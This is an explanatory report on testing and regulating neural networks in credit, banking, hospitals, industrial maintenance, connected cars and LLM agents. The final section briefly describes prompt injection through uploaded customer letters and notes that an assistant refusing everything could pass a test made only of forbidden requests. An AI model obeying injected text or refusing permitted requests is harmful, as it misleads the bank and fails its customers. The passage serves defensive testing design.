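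The judgment makes it easier to check whether an explanation is faithful, though it sets no test for this. Under the judgment, Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied people access when a trade secret was at stake. A company that claims a trade secret has to give the protected information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests case by case. An authority could therefore compare the explanation with the real calculation, even if the applicant never sees the calculation. For a neural network, the authority would also need a way to run the model.

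### What must an American lender explain?

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, entitle a rejected applicant to the specific principal reasons for the decision. The lender can state them at once or tell her that she may ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach the required score is not enough. The rule's official commentary says that the reasons must be factors the lender actually scored, and that the lender can't leave out a principal reason even if it would puzzle her. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Circular 2022-03* (2022) adds that a lender can't excuse vague or inaccurate reasons by pointing to the complexity of its algorithm.

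This duty would help the nurse more than a counterfactual about debt. Her notice would list "length of employment", and after twenty years in the same job she would see at once that the lender had the wrong data.

Yet the commentary accepts several methods of choosing the principal reasons, and they can give different results. Suppose an applicant scores 30 points for income and 25 for debts. People who only just passed average 40 and 45, while all applicants average 60 and 50. Her largest shortfall is on debts when she is compared with those who just passed (20 points, against 10 for income), but on income when she is compared with all applicants (30 points, against 25 for debts). The lender can lawfully use either comparison. A neural network doesn't assign points to each factor, so a lender using one first needs an attribution method such as Shapley values, which requires further choices.

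Under the commentary, the lender may also name a factor, such as "length of residence," without saying how it counted or how long would have been enough. An applicant who wants to change the result would learn more from the kind of explanation the CJEU suggested.

### How do bank supervisors deal with change over time?

A lender's network can get worse at predicting defaults even when the lender can explain every rejection correctly. Bank supervisors treat this as part of model risk, the risk of losses from decisions based on a faulty or misused model. On 17 April 2026, three American agencies replaced their 2011 guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). In Canada, *Guideline E-23* (2025) from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) takes effect on 1 May 2027. The Bank of Russia has issued recommendations for auditing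 the internal models that banks use to calculate credit risk for their capital requirements.

| | United States | Canada | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it is for | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | All federally regulated financial institutions | Banks that use internal ratings for capital, or want permission to |
| Validation | Usually before first use, with objective expert challenge | Review independent of the developers | On borrowers left out of development, and on a later period if there is enough data |
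| Change over time | Monitoring, with performance thresholds set by the bank | Monitoring for drift, with thresholds set by the institution | Regular validation on a later period; "yellow" and "red" warning signals |
| Explainability | Interpretability measures are one option for checking a model's design | Requirements depend on purpose, autonomy and effect on customers | Each factor's influence has to fit economic logic |

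The American text is the weakest of the three. The Federal Reserve says that ignoring the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism", although the agencies can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. A bank with an urgent need can use a model before validating it, with closer monitoring or limits on its use. The guidance covers an ordinary credit-scoring network but not generative or agentic AI. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026). The agencies plan to ask for information on how banks use AI, so further changes are possible.

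Canada's *Guideline E-23* contains two checks that could have caught the nurse's blank field. Institutions should analyse missing values, and they should make sure that the data a model receives in use is consistent with the data used to develop it. OSFI also wants institutions to plan for models that adjust their own parameters and for model failures. According to the letter published with the guideline, OSFI added guidance on explainability because respondents had asked for more. Each institution still decides what level of explainability to require, and it can approve a model with known weaknesses if it has safeguards or can justify using the model.

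The Russian recommendations contain the most specific tests. One is for a "cliff effect" between models. If a bank uses one model for small companies and another for medium-sized ones, two otherwise identical companies just either side of the revenue boundary should get similar default probabilities. This tests stability where a tiny change in revenue changes which model is used. Auditors also check that the program in daily use gives the same ratings as the developers' version, and they recalculate the warning indicators themselves.

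The rule on economic logic is easy to apply to a scorecard, where more debt always lowers the score. In a neural network, more debt could raise the predicted risk for one applicant and lower it for another, so testers would need many examples or a formal proof to check the rule. The recommendations seem to be written for conventional statistical models. Interfax's *Russian Central Bank Governor Nabiullina advises banks to test AI models in-house* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the governor was open to AI in this area once banks had tried it on their own processes.

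The Bank of Russia announced separate guidance on AI security in *AI security in finance* (2026). The guidance defines data drift and lists poor explainability as a risk. If AI runs a critical process automatically and the risk is high, the bank recommends that a person check the results and be able to change them. The guidance may soon matter to many firms, since two thirds of financial organisations in the bank's 2025 survey used AI or planned to within three years. Risk management was among the most common uses.

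### A sepsis model that did worse in the hospital

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, an American supplier of health records software, sold a model that gives each patient a sepsis score every few minutes. It is a regression model, not a neural network, but the problem is the same. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of 0.63 over 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital.

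At the hospital's alert threshold, the model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the 2,552 stays with sepsis. Only 12% of the patients with an alert had sepsis. Much of the gap in AUC was due to timing. The AUC rose to 0.80 when the researchers also counted scores from the three hours after sepsis began, but an alert is of little use once doctors already know the patient has sepsis.

These figures show that the model performed worse in real use than in the developer's tests, but not that it decayed over time. Evidence of change over time comes from the pandemic, when daily alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021). Some of the extra alerts were probably right, since the remaining patients were sicker. But the Michigan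 hospital switched its alerts off in April 2020 because too many were spurious, according to *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021).

Monitoring the AUC alone can miss changes in the accuracy of predicted risks. Davis, Lasko and colleagues tracked seven models of kidney injury, including a neural network, over nine years (*Calibration Drift in Regression and Machine Learning Models for Acute Kidney Injury*, 2017). The models continued to rank patients about equally well, but they increasingly overestimated the risk. If every predicted risk doubles, the ranking and the AUC stay the same, but a hospital that treats everyone above 10% will treat far more patients.

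American rules on disclosure may be getting weaker. From January 2025, suppliers of certified health records software had to give users details of the predictive tools they supplied, including the training data, tests on outside data, and plans for monitoring, although they could mark the outside tests as "not available". In December 2025 the US health department proposed removing these requirements. If a tool counts as a medical device, the Food and Drug Administration can approve a plan for future updates in advance, including the tests each update must pass.

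In the EU, medical-device law already requires manufacturers to collect and review data on how their products perform after sale. The AI Act adds its own monitoring duty for high-risk devices from August 2028. Neither limits how far a model's AUC may fall. After the Michigan result, a hospital would be wise to run any such model on its own patients for a few months before turning on its alerts.

### Testing a network that predicts breakdowns

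In predictive maintenance, a network uses sensor readings from a machine to predict when a part will fail. Few laws require a robustness test for such a network unless it is a safety component, so the supplier and the customer usually settle the test plan between themselves.

Each kind of fault needs its own perturbation:

- **Missing values.** A broken sensor may send nothing, send 0 or repeat its last reading. Testers should try all three, because a network that handles a marked gap may take a 0 for a machine at rest.
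- **Noise.** Its size should come from the sensor's data sheet or from recordings, and it should include occasional spikes as well as small random errors.
- **Sensor drift.** The error should grow slowly, as it does in an ageing sensor. Independent errors at each reading partly cancel out over a day, but a drift does not.
- **Changed operating conditions.** A pump that runs faster also vibrates more and gets hotter. Altering one column in software would describe a pump that can't exist, so testers need recordings from real machines or a good physical simulation.

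This example test plan uses invented numbers. A network reads the last 30 days of vibration, temperature and speed data from a water pump and predicts whether a bearing will fail within 14 days. Its domain of use is one model of pump, running at 1,200 to 1,800 revolutions per minute, with a reading every ten minutes. The test data come from the year after the training data end. They cover 200 pumps that failed and 2,000 that stayed healthy, with only one 30-day series from each pump to keep the cases close to independent.

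The customer sets two limits in advance. Under any perturbation, the share of failures detected may fall by at most 5 percentage points, and the network may raise false alarms on at most 5% of healthy pumps. With a forecast every fortnight, a 5% false alarm rate would cause about 1.3 needless inspections per pump per year, which the customer can afford. The network passes only if the whole 95% interval for each measure lies within its limit.

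| Test | Failures detected, of 200 | False alarms, of 2,000 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 180 | 60 | Baseline |
| Six hours of vibration readings missing in the last two days | 178 | 70 | Pass |
| Random noise of 5% on each vibration reading | 177 | 76 | Pass |
| Temperature sensor drifts up by 3°C over 30 days | 186 | 180 | Fail |
| Temperature sensor drifts down by 3°C over 30 days | 172 | 40 | Not passed |

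The upward drift makes healthy pumps look hot, so the network detects more failures but raises false alarms on 9% of healthy pumps. The downward drift hides real overheating, so detection falls by 4 points. That is under the limit, but if the network misses 10 failures it used to detect and detects 2 new ones, the interval for the fall runs from about 1 to 7 points. The supplier could test more failed pumps or recalibrate the temperature sensors more often. If the plan had averaged the two directions, the fall in detection would have been only half a point.

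The plan leaves out speeds above 1,800 revolutions per minute because they lie outside the domain. If a customer wants to run the pumps faster, the supplier needs new recordings and a new test. The network can at least take the speed as an input and give no forecast when the speed is too high.

Failures are the scarcest part of the data because careful companies replace bearings before they break. A working network makes failures even scarcer. Once engineers replace a bearing after every alarm, nobody finds out whether it would have failed, so the false alarm rate cannot be calculated from the maintenance records. The customer can keep testing the network by having someone open a sample of the removed bearings and record how worn they were.

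## What is required of networks in connected vehicles?

A car can endanger pedestrians, who have no say in what a supplier and its customer agree to test, so governments regulate vehicles and decide who has to check them. Most of their rules require tests of the whole vehicle or an argument from the manufacturer, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe, and few require a neural network to be tested on its own.

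### Where the networks are, and what connection adds

Perception networks turn data from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner) into a list of objects, such as "pedestrian, 40 metres ahead". Prediction networks estimate where those objects will be over the next few seconds. Other networks monitor the driver's eyes and head for signs of distraction or sleep.

A connected car may also use a neural network to detect false messages. Cars with short-range radio can broadcast their position and speed as often as ten times a second. A digital signature shows that a message came from a certified radio, but not that its content is true. The network therefore looks for contradictions, such as a car that reports braking 50 metres ahead when the camera shows an empty road. With 50 cars in range, it has to check up to 500 messages a second. At that rate, if it wrongly rejects 0.1% of true messages,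 it discards one about every two seconds, and any of these could be a real warning.

Connection also lets a manufacturer replace a neural network remotely, which can fix or introduce a fault in 400,000 cars overnight. An attacker who breaks into the update server could reach the whole fleet, whereas a sticker on a road sign can mislead only the cars that pass it. The car also depends on outside sources of data, such as maps and roadside cameras, that the manufacturer may not control.

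### Five standards for one pedestrian detector

Five engineering standards cover different ways in which a car could hit a pedestrian:

| Standard | What it covers | Example for a pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262:2018 | Faults in electronics and software | A memory fault changes one of the network's weights |
| ISO 21448:2022 | Hazards without a fault | Everything works as designed, but the camera can't see far enough in fog |
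| ISO/PAS 8800:2024 | Errors of AI elements | The training data contained too few foggy images |
| ISO/SAE 21434:2021 | Cybersecurity | Someone forges an update and installs a manipulated network |
| ANSI/UL 4600 | The safety case, meaning the whole argument that the vehicle is safe | The argument assumes that radar covers for the camera, but nobody tested this |

ISO 26262 grades each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises, and how easily the driver could prevent the harm. The grade determines how strictly engineers have to work. ISO/SAE 21434 grades threats by their impact and by how feasible an attack is.

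*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) applies both procedures to one camera-based perception system. It rates all three of its robustness threats as high risks, including a sticker that makes a network see a parked vehicle as empty road, and a lack of explainability as a medium risk, because it hides an attack but does not cause one. These ratings are expert judgments, not measurements, but they show why the two procedures should be used together. The weakness that lets a sticker fool the network may also make it fail on a dirty windscreen, and two separate teams could each assume the other was handling it.

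Not every network needs all five standards. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) treats ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 as sufficient for a network that estimates how much charge is left in a car's battery, because the system has no complex sensors. ISO 21448 is mainly for functions that have to perceive the vehicle's surroundings.

### What does ISO/PAS 8800 require?

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is a Publicly Available Specification, which ISO can publish faster than a full International Standard. It extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI. Under it, manufacturers derive safety requirements for the AI system, manage the data, verify and validate the system, analyse its errors, and monitor it on the road. They combine the evidence into an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

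The document sets no pass mark for robustness. According to the introduction, "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" because uses of AI vary so much and the technology changes so quickly. One clause covers designing metrics and thresholds and another covers virtual and physical testing, but the manufacturer has to work out the numbers for its own car.

The specification's introduction names ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, the 2021 overview in the international robustness series, as an optional source of additional guidance on properties relevant to safety. It does not mention Part 2, which covers formal verification.

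*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that, for cars that drive themselves part of the time, existing standards do not provide a way to convert the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that somebody has already done this conversion.

Suppose, for example, that a manufacturer accepts one collision with an undetected pedestrian per 10 million hours of driving, and that a car meets a pedestrian in its path once every 10 hours. The car can then miss one pedestrian in a million. To show this by the 3/n rule, the manufacturer would need about three million encounters without a miss, or 30 million hours of driving. If radar catches 99% of the pedestrians that the camera misses, the camera can miss one in 10,000, and 30,000 encounters are enough. But the 99% has to hold for the pedestrians that the camera misses.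 If both sensors tend to miss small children, the limit of one in 10,000 is far too loose for the camera.

Another gap in the scope particularly affects connected cars. ISO/PAS 8800 covers a car's interactions with AI outside it, but not the development of that AI. If the Munich crossing camera sends a warning to approaching cars, the car's manufacturer has to consider what happens when the warning is wrong. The camera's developer can follow other guidance, or use ISO/PAS 8800 as a reference if there is none.

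### Explanations for engineers and crash investigators

Pavlitska and colleagues write that ISO/PAS 8800 directly addresses the lack of explainability in neural networks, yet their comparison table leaves its explainability box empty. The headings of ISO's final draft suggest that the text is right, since an annex covers saliency maps and "interpretable latent features", which are internal quantities that people can make sense of. However, the annex is informative rather than mandatory, so a manufacturer can conform without using either.

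The specification describes errors as a chain in which some condition triggers a weakness, the weakness causes an AI error, and the error spreads through the system. *Output Type Before Quality*, a 2026 paper by Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA, argues that an explanation used to identify hazards must therefore show causes and effects in order. SHAP, a common tool for estimating Shapley values, produces a ranked list of features, and no improvement to SHAP would turn that list into a chain.

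The researchers derived 19 criteria from ISO/PAS 8800, ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and AMLAS, a British method for arguing that machine learning is safe. They then scored six kinds of explanation on whether their type of output could meet each criterion. Structural causal models, which are graphs with arrows from causes to effects, scored much higher than the others for identifying hazards, managing data and investigating incidents. This result depends largely on interpreting "cause" in a strict statistical sense, and the researchers acknowledge that other interpretations would favour causal methods less.

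Their own experiment shows the danger of judging a method by its type of output. They took 1,996 recorded driving clips, altered them in software in seven ways at several strengths, and ran them through a network that outputs a planned path and a written reason for it. A plain comparison of clean and altered clips showed that all seven changes affected the path. The causal model found a causal route for only three: brightness, darkness and random noise. It missed fog, rain, motion blur and a blocked sensor.

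So an investigator who relied on this causal graph after a crash in fog could wrongly rule out the fog. SHAP did not do much better, placing the actual disturbance among its top five features in 52.9% of the checked cases where the network failed without warning. For now, the plain comparison seems the best place to start an investigation, since it needs no explanation method.

### Who approves a car?

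Most large car markets outside North America use some form of type approval, in which an authority must approve a model before anyone can sell it. In Germany, the Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) grants the approval, and accredited laboratories called technical services carry out the tests. Under a 1958 UN agreement, countries that apply the same UN regulation accept each other's approvals. The Munich crossing camera lacked this kind of legal recognition.

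| UN regulation | Subject | What it means for a neural network | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 152 | Automatic emergency braking | The car has to brake for a pedestrian dummy on a dry road in daylight | In force |
| 155 | Cybersecurity | The manufacturer has to analyse threats, including false messages from other vehicles, and manage them | In force |
| 156 | Software updates | The manufacturer has to assess and record each update's effect on approved systems | In force |
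| 157 | Automated lane keeping on motorways | The car has to pass track tests, including one with a crossing pedestrian | In force |
| 185 | Automated driving systems in general | The manufacturer has to present a safety case and monitor the cars on the road | Not yet in force |

Regulation 157 covers Level 3 driving, in which the car drives itself under set conditions and the driver takes over when it asks. (Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) wrongly groups it with driver assistance, in which the driver has to watch the road all the time.)

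Regulation 185 still has one legal step to complete, although news reports in June 2026 described it as adopted. A UN forum voted for it on 24 June, and the United Nations (2026) formally notified the member countries on 30 July. It will count as adopted, and enter into force, unless more than one fifth of them object within six months. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* gives the number of member countries as 62, so 13 objections by the end of January 2027 would block it. That is unlikely, because more than half of the member countries took part in the vote and all of those voted in favour.

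The new regulation relies less on fixed tests than the older ones do. According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), it depends more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria". The car must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Manufacturers must support this claim with simulation, track tests and road tests, and the approval authority reviews their argument.

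This approach makes sense for fog, because a car can compensate when its network performs worse. If fog halves the distance at which the network detects pedestrians, the car can slow down, as a careful driver would. A car that is safe at 30 km/h might fail a test that set a fixed limit on the network's loss of accuracy.

The drawback is that two manufacturers can use different standards of careful driving. A proposal for the accompanying guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would let them model a reference driver, define careful behaviour directly, or combine the two, and would rank none of these approaches above the others. One company could assume a driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds and another a driver who takes 1.5 seconds. At 50 km/h, the second driver travels about 10 metres further before braking. The approval authority would have to notice and judge this difference. The regulation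 is likely to enter into force before the guidance is ready. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives March 2027 as the earliest date for adopting the guidance.

The list of things a car must respond to is not yet settled. In May 2026, the organisation Sentient Futures proposed that the definition of "other road user" include animals. Some experts wondered whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the question.

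### The AI Act reaches cars by a detour

The AI Act amended the EU's vehicle laws so that the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new vehicle rules about AI safety components. The Act's robustness article, Article 15, doesn't apply directly to cars, so a carmaker's pedestrian detector has to comply with the Commission's type-approval rules instead. One example is *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers fully automated vehicles.

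This avoids two overlapping approvals for the same camera. It also means a future harmonised standard on robustness will not automatically give a carmaker a presumption of conformity.

### Self-certification in the United States, and new rules in China

American manufacturers certify that their own cars meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and no authority has to approve a model before sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) buys and tests some cars, investigates defects and can order recalls. Without prior approval, a new design can reach the road sooner, but a fault that no federal standard covers may be discovered only after people have been hurt.

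The United States has no federal safety standard specifically for automated driving, but it belongs to a second UN agreement, from 1998. Members of that agreement adopted Global Technical Regulation No. 26 on the same day as Regulation 185. The two regulations have the same technical content, but each country decides how to use No. 26. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), members are expected to start a process for incorporating all or part of such a text, or explain in writing why they can't. NHTSA is also preparing guidance on subjects such as safety cases and testing. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the comment period runs until July 2027, so final guidance is some way off.

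China requires new models to get government approval and is making more of its vehicle standards mandatory. GB 44495-2024, on cybersecurity, and GB 44496-2024, on software updates, began to apply to new models in January 2026. In September 2025 the industry ministry published a draft mandatory standard on driver assistance, proposed to apply to new models from January 2027. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that the ministry is also writing mandatory standards for Level 3 and Level 4 cars. (A Level 4 car needs no driver within the conditions it is designed for.) The Level 3 and Level 4 standards will build on the global regulation and add more detailed technical requirements. If they include numerical limits for perception, China could have specific tests for cars, as it already does for banks, while other countries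 leave the numbers to the manufacturer.

### A retrained pedestrian detector goes out as an update

Suppose a German manufacturer learns that its emergency braking system misses too many pedestrians in fog. Its engineers retrain the network on more images taken in fog and plan to send the new version to 400,000 cars.

They can't test the new network only in fog. As Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, explain, further training changes a network's weights and makes earlier proofs and validations obsolete. Here are invented results for 1,000 pedestrians in each condition:

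| Condition | Old network detects | New network detects |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 970 | 975 |
| Night | 930 | 905 |
| Fog | 820 | 900 |
| All 3,000 | 2,720 (90.7%) | 2,780 (92.7%) |

The new network is better overall but worse at night. If a typical car meets 1,000 pedestrians at night for every 100 in fog, the old network misses 88 of these 1,100 people (70 at night and 18 in fog) and the new one misses 105 (95 at night and 10 in fog), so the update would make these cars more dangerous. The manufacturer should therefore set a limit for each condition and weight the overall figure by how often each condition occurs.

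Suppose the engineers train the network again and remove the problem at night. These checks remain:

| Question | Document | What to repeat | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the network still detect people throughout its domain? | ISO/PAS 8800 | All the validation tests, on old and new data | Manufacturer |
| Has retraining created new weak spots? | ISO 21448 | The search for conditions that trigger errors, in simulation and on the road | Manufacturer |
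| Does the network run correctly and in time on the car's chip? | ISO 26262 | Integration tests on the same hardware | Manufacturer, with an independent assessor for the most serious hazards |
| Could someone alter the update? | ISO/SAE 21434 and UN Regulation 155 | Threat analysis and tests of the digital signature | Manufacturer; the authority has approved its management system |
| Does the update affect an approved system? | UN Regulation 156 | The assessment and its records | Manufacturer first, then the authority if the answer is yes |
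| Does the car still brake for a pedestrian? | UN Regulation 152 | Track tests, if the authority wants them | KBA, usually on the basis of a technical service's report |

Only the UN regulations are binding here, though a manufacturer can use the ISO documents as evidence. ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause on "re-training, re-validation, re-approval and re-deployment", but it does not empower any authority to grant approval.

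Under Regulation 156, the manufacturer itself assesses whether the update affects the approved braking system. If it concludes that the update does not, KBA may never examine the new network. That conclusion would be hard to defend for a retrained pedestrian detector, because the network determines when the car brakes. If the manufacturer notifies KBA, KBA can extend the approval based on documents or ask for new tests. Those tests would not have revealed the problem at night, because Regulation 152 tests braking for pedestrians in daylight.

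Regulation 156 is stricter about delivery. The car must have enough power to finish the installation, and if it fails, the car must return to the previous version or to a safe state. The manufacturer must also inform the owner. It would be sensible to send the update to 1% of the cars first and compare their records with the rest, although those 4,000 cars may drive through little fog in a week.

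In the United States, the same manufacturer could send the update without approval. If the old network's weakness in fog was a safety defect, the manufacturer would have to report the update to NHTSA as a recall. Tesla did this in December 2023, when it recalled about two million cars with a remote update to its Autopilot system. In China, the manufacturer would have to file the update with the industry ministry before sending it.

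If the detector belonged to an automated driving system under Regulation 185, the manufacturer would also have to revise its safety case, because any argument that relied on the old network's detection rates would no longer be valid.

### Rain, reflective jackets and stickers

Tests with real cars show how much the approval tests can leave out. In 2021 the American Automobile Association (AAA) tested four models with a device that sprayed water over the windscreen to imitate moderate to heavy rain. The cars hit a stationary dummy car in 17% of runs at 25 mph (40 km/h) and in 33% at 35 mph (56 km/h). With lane-keeping assistance, they left their lane in 69% of runs. The spray affected only the view through the windscreen. Real rain also wets the road and disturbs radar, so these figures may understate the problem.

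The braking tests in Regulation 152 would not have caught this, because they take place on a dry road. In other conditions, the regulation allows braking to be less effective, as long as the system does not switch off or unreasonably change its behaviour. Its section headed "Robustness" requires the car to pass each test twice, with a limited number of failures allowed. This shows only that the system is consistent in good weather, which is not robustness in the ISO sense.

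In January 2025 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, published tests with pedestrian dummies on a dark road. Three cars approached at 25 mph while the dummy wore black clothes, reflective strips or a reflective jacket. The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of its runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%, while the Subaru Forester hit it only once. The Honda and the Mazda performed worse when the dummy wore the reflective clothing that helps human drivers.

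As with image resizing, an engineer who chose perturbations by how difficult they look to a person would probably not have tested reflective clothing. The Forester's result shows that equipment already on sale can avoid the problem, so a rule requiring night tests with several kinds of clothing would be realistic. NHTSA's 2024 rule on emergency braking partly does this by including pedestrian tests in darkness. When the agency issued the rule, it set a deadline of September 2029.

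Altered signs have turned out to be less dangerous to commercial cars than early research suggested. In 2018, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and filmed it from a moving car. A network they had trained themselves misread it as the sign they intended in 84.8% of the video frames. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested published attacks on commercial cars' sign recognition. Some attacks worked every time against particular functions, but most did much worse than originally reported.

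One likely reason is that many commercial systems keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it. Suppose a sticker hides a sign in 85% of frames, and the camera takes 20 frames as the car approaches. If the frames were independent, the chance of missing the sign in all 20 would be 0.85²⁰, or about 4%. Successive frames look alike, so the real chance is higher, but it can still be far below 85%. Laboratory tests on single images could therefore greatly overstate the danger to the car. Memory can also help an attacker, because the system may retain a fake sign after the network stops detecting it.

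### Would the tests have prevented the crash in Tempe?

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed what the car's software did:

| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
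| 5.6 | Radar detected her, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification alternated between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | It changed to "bicycle" |
| 1.2 | The software recognised that a collision was imminent, but held back any action for one second |
| 0.2 | It sounded an alert and began to slow the car |

The car was travelling at about 70 km/h when it first detected her, roughly 110 metres away. Braking hard, at 7 metres per second squared, it could have stopped in 27 metres. It hit her at 63 km/h. Braking even 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut that speed to about 25 km/h.

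The sensors had therefore detected her in time. But the software discarded her earlier positions whenever it changed her classification, so it couldn't determine that she was moving into the car's path. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing the road outside a marked crossing. The NTSB said the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone, and criticised Uber's safety procedures and oversight of its drivers.

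An ordinary accuracy test could easily have missed the fault. "Bicycle" is a defensible label for a person pushing one, and a test on single images doesn't show what the software does when the label changes. A stability test on successive frames would have revealed the changing labels. Engineers would then have needed to test the whole system to discover that each change erased her path.

ISO 21448 did not exist in 2018, even as a preliminary specification. Its search for conditions that trigger hazards is the part of today's standards most likely to have helped, but only if someone had listed pedestrians who cross outside crosswalks. Uber's designers had left these pedestrians out of the software and could have left them out of the analysis too. Under UL 4600 or Regulation 185, an outside assessor or authority would have had a chance to notice the omission in the safety case.

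A track test like the one in Regulation 157, in which a pedestrian dummy crosses in front of the car, would have been more reliable because the manufacturer can't leave the scenario out. It might still have missed the fault if the dummy had no bicycle and the software had classified it consistently. Regulation 185 would be stronger if it required a short list of such tests alongside the safety case, in daylight, at night and in rain, and made manufacturers repeat them after every update to a perception network.

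## Do these standards work for large language models and agents?

A pedestrian detector normally gives the same answer each time it gets the same image, and testers can check that answer against a label. A large language model (LLM), a network trained on vast amounts of text, is harder to test. It writes its answer one word or part of a word at a time and usually picks each piece partly at random, so the same question can get different answers, several of which may be right. An agent is an LLM that works in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a payment system, so an early mistake can spoil every later step.

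The draft on statistical robustness tests, ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3, applies to LLMs because they are neural networks. To test an assistant that answers customers' questions, blocks lost cards and refunds fees, a bank using the draft would start by describing the domain of use, listing the perturbations and setting a threshold.

### The domain becomes a policy

The bank's customers can type anything, including requests for poems or for a neighbour's account balance, so a description of the expected inputs will miss much of what they type. The bank needs a policy that states which requests the assistant should fulfil, refuse or pass to a person. Testers then need requests of all three kinds, because an assistant that refuses everything would score perfectly on a test made up only of forbidden requests.

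Out-of-distribution inputs are also hard to identify. The bank probably rents its model from a developer that doesn't publish the training data, so the bank can't tell whether a question about an unusual mortgage is new to the model.

For an agent, the domain also includes the documents it reads and the actions it can take. A letter that a customer uploads may contain text that the model mistakes for an instruction. Although the bank can't list every possible letter, it can list every action the assistant can take. If the payment system rejects refunds above €50 a day per customer, no text can make the assistant refund one customer €5,000 in a day. That limit is ordinary software, which is much easier to check than a language model.

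### Perturbations without a fixed output

An LLM's output may change even when its input doesn't, which makes stability hard to test. Testers can set the "temperature", which controls the randomness, to zero, but some variation remains. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a group of government institutes called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, attributes some of this to the way providers process requests in batches.

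The bank therefore has to measure this background variation first. Suppose testers ask 1,000 questions twice in the same words, and 120 answers change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. They then reword the questions, and 150 answers change. Rewording seems to add only about 3 percentage points, but a tester who skipped the first step would attribute all 15 to rewording.

Someone also has to check that the new wording means the same as the original. "Cancel my card" and "freeze my card" look alike, but the customer can undo only the freeze.

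*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) found that changing only the format of prompts, such as the spacing and capital letters, moved one model's accuracy by up to 76 points. Some of this sensitivity may come from how answers are scored. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates and found that much of the variation came from rigid scoring, for example when a program failed to recognise a correct answer in an unexpected form. The variation shrank substantially when another LLM judged the answers.

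Rewording still affects scores after that correction. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on paraphrased questions from six benchmarks. Scores fell significantly, although the models' ranking stayed fairly stable. Published scores are therefore more reliable for comparing models than for judging whether any of them meets the bank's threshold.

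*LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) is probably the most useful experiment for the bank. It split complete instructions into pieces and tested 15 models on six tasks. When a model got all the pieces in one message, it kept about 95% of its original performance on average, so the rewording did little harm. When it got them one message at a time, performance fell by an average of 39%. The models' best runs became only somewhat worse, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. Customers often explain a problem bit by bit, and a benchmark of complete questions would miss this weakness. Newer models may do better, but the bank would have to test that on its own conversations.

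Tests of agents need further perturbations, such as a tool that times out or returns its data in a different order. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes a study of 14 models with over 500 benchmark runs. The agents often coped well with real technical faults but failed when an instruction was reworded.

### What does a threshold mean for an agent?

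Suppose the bank requires its assistant to complete 70% of tasks, and tests two candidates by running every task five times. Agent A has a 70% chance of success on each attempt at any task. Agent B always completes the same 70% of tasks and always fails the rest.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 70% | 70% |
| Tasks completed at least once in five runs | 99.8% | 70% |
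| Tasks completed in all five runs | 17% | 70% |

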